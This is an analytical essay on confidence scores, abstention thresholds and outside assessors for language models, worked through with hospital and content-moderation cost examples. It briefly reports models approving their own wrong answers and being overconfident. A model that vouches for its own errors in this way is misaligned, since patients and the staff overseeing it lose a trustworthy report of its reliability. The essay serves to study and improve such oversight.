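Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a hospital can tolerate a 1% error rate among the answers it shows. A confidence score ranks 90 of the 100 wrong answers below every right answer and the other 10 above every right answer, which gives it an AUROC of 0.90. Any threshold that lets a right answer through also lets those 10 errors through. The error rate is lowest when the hospital shows all 900 right answers along with the 10 errors, but that is still 1.1%, so this score cannot meet the requirement.

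Another score ranks half of the right answers above every wrong one and mixes the other half randomly with the wrong ones. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but the hospital can accept the top 450 answers without error.

AUROC gives the same weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the system would withhold both. A hospital using the system needs to know how many wrong answers score above its threshold and how many questions the system can still answer. Two methods with the same AUROC can differ greatly on both.

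### How many questions an outside predictor can clear

PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a model and an assessor as a pair. The score is the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the accuracy of the accepted answers above a required level. For example, if a pair can accept at most 60% of the questions while staying above 90% accuracy, its score at the 90% level is 60%.

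Researchers paired 41 models with simple assessors that read an embedding of each question. They trained the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another. The best pairs did well when the required accuracy was 80%, but at 90% and 95% they could accept a considerably smaller share of the questions. The researchers attribute this drop to the assessors' difficulty anticipating failures.

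If a model is right on 75% of questions, even a perfect assessor can accept at most 94% of its answers (75/80) while keeping accuracy among them at 80%. The limit falls to 83% for 90% accuracy and 79% for 95%. Any further loss occurs because the assessor fails to separate right answers from wrong ones and so withholds some that are right.

The best pairs usually included an accurate model, but accuracy alone did not determine the ranking. A less accurate model can be the better choice if its failures are easier to predict, because the pair can then accept more questions at the required level. The ranking also changed with the required level, so the best pair at 80% may not be the best at 95%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that the assessors were not trained on, pairs accepted smaller shares of the questions, and different pairs ranked highest.

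These results limit how far an assessor can replace self-assessment. The assessors were basic, and demand ratings or a correctness model that reads the answer might clear more questions for the model to answer. But even the strictest level in PredictaBoard allows one wrong answer in 20, more than twice the error rate that the hospital's threshold permits.

### Medical exam questions

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence on how many wrong answers pass a confidence threshold. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model gave to that letter.

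Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all nine models. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, with 89% of questions right, the AUROC was 0.87 for token probability and 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy and the published shares of right and wrong answers above each threshold give the approximate outcome per 1,000 questions.

| Outcome for GPT-4o | Stated confidence | Token probability |
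|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 587 | 703 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 29 | 14 |
| Right answers withheld | 303 | 187 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 81 | 96 |
| Coverage | 62% | 72% |
| Risk | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Token probability and stated confidence both come from GPT-4o itself, but using token probability halved the confident errors and left more questions answered. With the hospital's costs, however, the 14 errors and 283 referrals under the token-probability threshold would cost about $20,000, the same as sending all 1,000 questions to the pharmacist. Stated confidence would cost about $36,000.

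A stricter threshold might do better. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the largest difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. This method doesn't consider how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary abstention. They also chose the thresholds using the same questions they used for the results, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. GPT-4o's best threshold for token probability rounded to 100%. Its probabilities were so close to 1 that a hospital would have to recalibrate them before applying the 98% rule.

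Filtering answers by the model's stated confidence let through 26% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but over half for six of the other eight models, including 91% for GPT-3.5 and 72% for Llama 3.1 70B. Filtering by token probability instead cut Llama's figure to 9.6%.

None of these models is newer than 2024. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. They showed each model its own answer and asked how certain it was. The table gives averages over the specialties.

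| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, so a hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could end up with misleading confidence scores. Calibration error also varied by subject. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.02 or 0.03 by chance, but that is too small to explain the whole difference.

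The study is little help in setting a threshold because it reports neither AUROCs nor the number of errors above any confidence level. The average gap of six points may be larger or smaller at high confidence, where the hospital would set its threshold. A calibration error of 0.10 does not mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has the same calibration error but never expresses high confidence.

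### Questions that nobody should answer yet

Exam questions supply all the facts needed for an answer, but a doctor may ask a model about a patient whose key test result is missing. The model should then abstain, however much it knows about medicine. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models with expert-level exam scores had trouble adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question lacked necessary information.

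A model could give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones and still fail to notice that none of the listed options is correct. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues that these may be separate abilities, and re-examines the same set of questions with two newer models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. A developer therefore shouldn't infer from a good AUROC on ordinary questions that a model will abstain when information is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) proposes testing this directly by removing context from medical questions and adding an explicit option to abstain.

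Sampling consistency is also a poor guide to correctness on hard clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. The best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy and were overconfident, and smaller models were worse. We would expect this overconfidence if the models made the same mistake on every attempt.

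### Conversations about patients' notes

In a conversation, a wrong early answer can spoil later ones, so a system may need to decide after each reply whether to continue. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested this on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about given texts in which a question may depend on earlier ones. The target model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, got 81.2% of individual replies right, but only 16.1% of whole conversations, which averaged 13.5 replies.

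The researchers compared several methods of scoring confidence in each reply. For one of these, the separate scorer, they fine-tuned another copy of the original Llama model on graded replies. The false-alarm column shows the share of correct replies that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the wrong ones.

| Source | AUROC | False alarms at 90% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
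| Model's stated confidence | 0.624 | 58.7% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.665 | 47.6% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.919 | 16.9% |
| Separate trained scorer | 0.952 | 16.9% |

In this test, graded examples mattered much more than having a judge from a different developer. GPT-4.1 mini, which came from another company, was only slightly better than the target model's own stated confidence. The trained scorer was far better, even though it shared its origin with the target model.

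Mavi and colleagues also tested a trained scorer on conversations about real patients' notes. It had an AUROC of 0.940, and when set to catch 90% of wrong replies, it also flagged 15.2% of right ones. The researchers work for a health company, Dyania Health, and can't release the data, so nobody else can check the result. They also don't report the sample size, so readers can't judge how precise it is.

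If the figures are right, their usefulness depends on how often the target model is wrong. With 50 errors in 1,000 replies, the system would accept 806 right replies and 5 wrong ones, a risk of 0.6%. With 200 errors, it would accept 678 right replies and 20 wrong ones, a risk of 2.9%. A hospital with harder questions than the test's could exceed its 2% limit even with the same scorer, AUROC and threshold.

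### Abstention in content moderation

Moderation systems decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and can pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a model could answer "yes" or "no", or abstain because the evidence was inconclusive or because the policy's definition did not settle the case. A reviewer can deal with missing evidence, but a gap in the policy calls for a change to the guidelines.

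On a set of 1,500 short videos, the models used these options to abstain in fewer than 5% of cases, although they were wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. Even if every abstention had fallen on an error, many errors would have remained.

The researchers therefore trained a simple regression on graded decisions to predict whether a model was right. The inputs were the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had tried to abstain. These signals all came from the model itself, but the regression used outside grades to set their weights. The researchers left out signals from written reasoning because asking the models to reason first had raised their confidence and made it less accurate.

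On English texts, the regression had a higher AUROC than the best single measure based on token probabilities for all seven models. The gain ranged from 0.002 for GPT-4o to 0.099 for GPT-4o mini. On the videos, in 12 languages, its AUROC was higher for only three of nine models. Stated confidence contributed something, since removing it raised the researchers' measure of cost by roughly 5% to 15%.

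For GPT-4o mini's decisions on texts, the regression sent 148 cases to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best single measure. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the cost from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Trusting the model on every case cost $127 with 135 errors, or about $0.94 per error. Each review cost 64% as much as an error, about $0.60, so 148 reviews would cost $89, which is more than the reported total. Solving the formula for the number of errors caught gives about 95. The reviews and the 40 missed errors would then cost about $127, the same as using no reviewers. Using the single measure would cost about $229.

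The threshold rule explains the poor return. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it saves money only if the model's chance of being right is below 36%. Counting the benefit twice raises that threshold to 68%, which sends too many cases to reviewers. The regression's better targeting would still save money where errors are more expensive. If each error cost twice as much, the total cost would be $254 with no reviewers and $164 with the same 148 cases sent to them.

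Sending fewer cases to reviewers can also let more errors pass as reliable. The regression referred only 20 of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's decisions on videos, compared with 90 for the best single measure. Bachar and colleagues count this as a 22% saving, but the test contained 45 errors, so at least 25 must have passed as reliable.

### What statistical guarantees add

A developer can get a statistical guarantee for a threshold by grading answers that pass it. Suppose the developer fixes the threshold, then grades n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. So after grading 299 accepted answers without finding an error, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. If the system accepts 60% of questions, collecting that many answers takes about 500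 questions.

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed to support a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

For a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995 accepted answers without an error.

The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing these grades. If they try 20 thresholds and keep one that passes, it is more likely to have passed by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that chooses the threshold as part of the procedure. For each threshold, it estimates the error rate among accepted answers and computes an upper limit that accounts for sample size. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target.

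The method can guarantee an error limit with any confidence score, whether it comes from self-assessment or an outside predictor. A better score lets the system answer more questions within that limit. If the score is no better than guessing, a model that is 90% accurate could meet a 1% error limit only by refusing almost every question.

*Conformal prediction*, which *Knowing When to Abstain* applies to medical questions, returns a set of options guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A system can answer when the set has one option and abstain when it has several. But the 95% applies to all the questions together, so the error rate on the answered ones can exceed 5%. If 400 of 1,000 questions produced a single option and all 50 permitted failures were among them, the system would be wrong on 12.5% of the questions it answers.

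A limit on average risk can hide a high error rate on one subject in the same way. If 2% of the accepted answers concern a rare disease and 40% of those are wrong, they add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. The system could pass a test for a 1% error limit and still be unfit for patients with that disease. A hospital that wants a 1% limit in each of 20 specialties needs 299 error-free answers from each, or nearly 6,000 in total.

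All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the tested ones and that the grades are right. A new version of the model, a new group of patients or a change in how staff phrase their questions can make the first assumption false without changing the confidence scores, and the developer then needs a fresh sample.

### The case for an independent source, and the reply

A hospital could try to meet its limit using only the target model's own confidence. The main argument against this is that the model may fail to detect some of its own errors. The models in *Verification Mirage* approved most of their own wrong answers about medical images.

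Training can add to the problem, because the usual right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a mistake and an admission of ignorance. A hospital, however, may consider a mistake 50 times as bad as a referral. The model also normally has no record of its past results, so it can repeat an error with the same confidence even after experts have corrected it many times.

But an outside source isn't always better. It may have less knowledge than the target model or rely on an outdated record, and it can perform poorly on unfamiliar questions, as the assessors in PredictaBoard did. The target model's own signals at least come from its current version and depend on the question being asked.

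Outside records can also improve the use of the model's own signals, so the hospital can use both. The moderation study did this by training a regression on those signals. A simpler option is to answer only when both sources pass their thresholds. Suppose a model gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers, and each source accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Either source alone would accept 720 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a risk of 1.4%.

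If the two sources make their mistakes independently, both will accept 576 right answers and 1 wrong one, a risk of 0.2%. If the second source instead accepts half of the wrong answers the first accepted, 5 errors remain and the risk is 0.9%. In both cases coverage falls from 73% to about 58%. Adding the second source means refusing 144 more right answers, so the hospital needs to know how many confident errors it will catch.

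A model's low confidence is a good reason to withhold an answer, because a needless referral costs only $20. There is much less reason to show an answer just because the model is confident, since some confident answers are wrong and each of those costs $1,000. Xiao and colleagues found that an outside predictor greatly increased the share of questions Llama3-70B could answer at a 5% error limit, so adding outside evidence can sometimes reduce refusals.

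### What independence should mean

A second source can differ from the target model in its training data, its evidence or the institution that runs it, and each difference protects against a different problem.

A second source with different training data helps when the target model has learned something false that the second source has not. Choosing a model from another company is an unreliable way to find such a source, because models from different companies often share wrong answers.

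A second source protects more directly when it uses different evidence, such as a drug label, a laboratory result or a record of the model's past mistakes. If the model has learned an outdated dose, checking a current label can reveal the error even if every available model has learned the same dose. The scorer that Mavi and colleagues trained had this kind of independence because, although it started from the same Llama model, it had seen graded replies.

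A developer who sells a model benefits if it answers more questions, and may choose an easy test or a lenient threshold. A hospital can remove this conflict of interest by writing its own questions and grading the answers. But if it grades them with a similar language model and no reference answers, this does nothing about errors the two models share.

To measure the independence that matters most for safety, a hospital can collect the target model's confident errors and count how many the second source flags. A source that flags 60 of 100 removes most of the dangerous answers, even if the same company built both, while one that flags only 5 adds little protection, even if it comes from another company and has a high AUROC on ordinary questions. The errors have to come from the hospital's own work, because those on exam questions may be easier to spot.

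The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Boie and colleagues note, but this does not guarantee a check that is independent of the model. A reviewer who sees only an answer and the model's stated confidence of 98% has no second estimate of whether the answer is right. To catch a confident error, the reviewer needs either the expertise and time to judge the answer unaided or separate evidence, such as the drug label.
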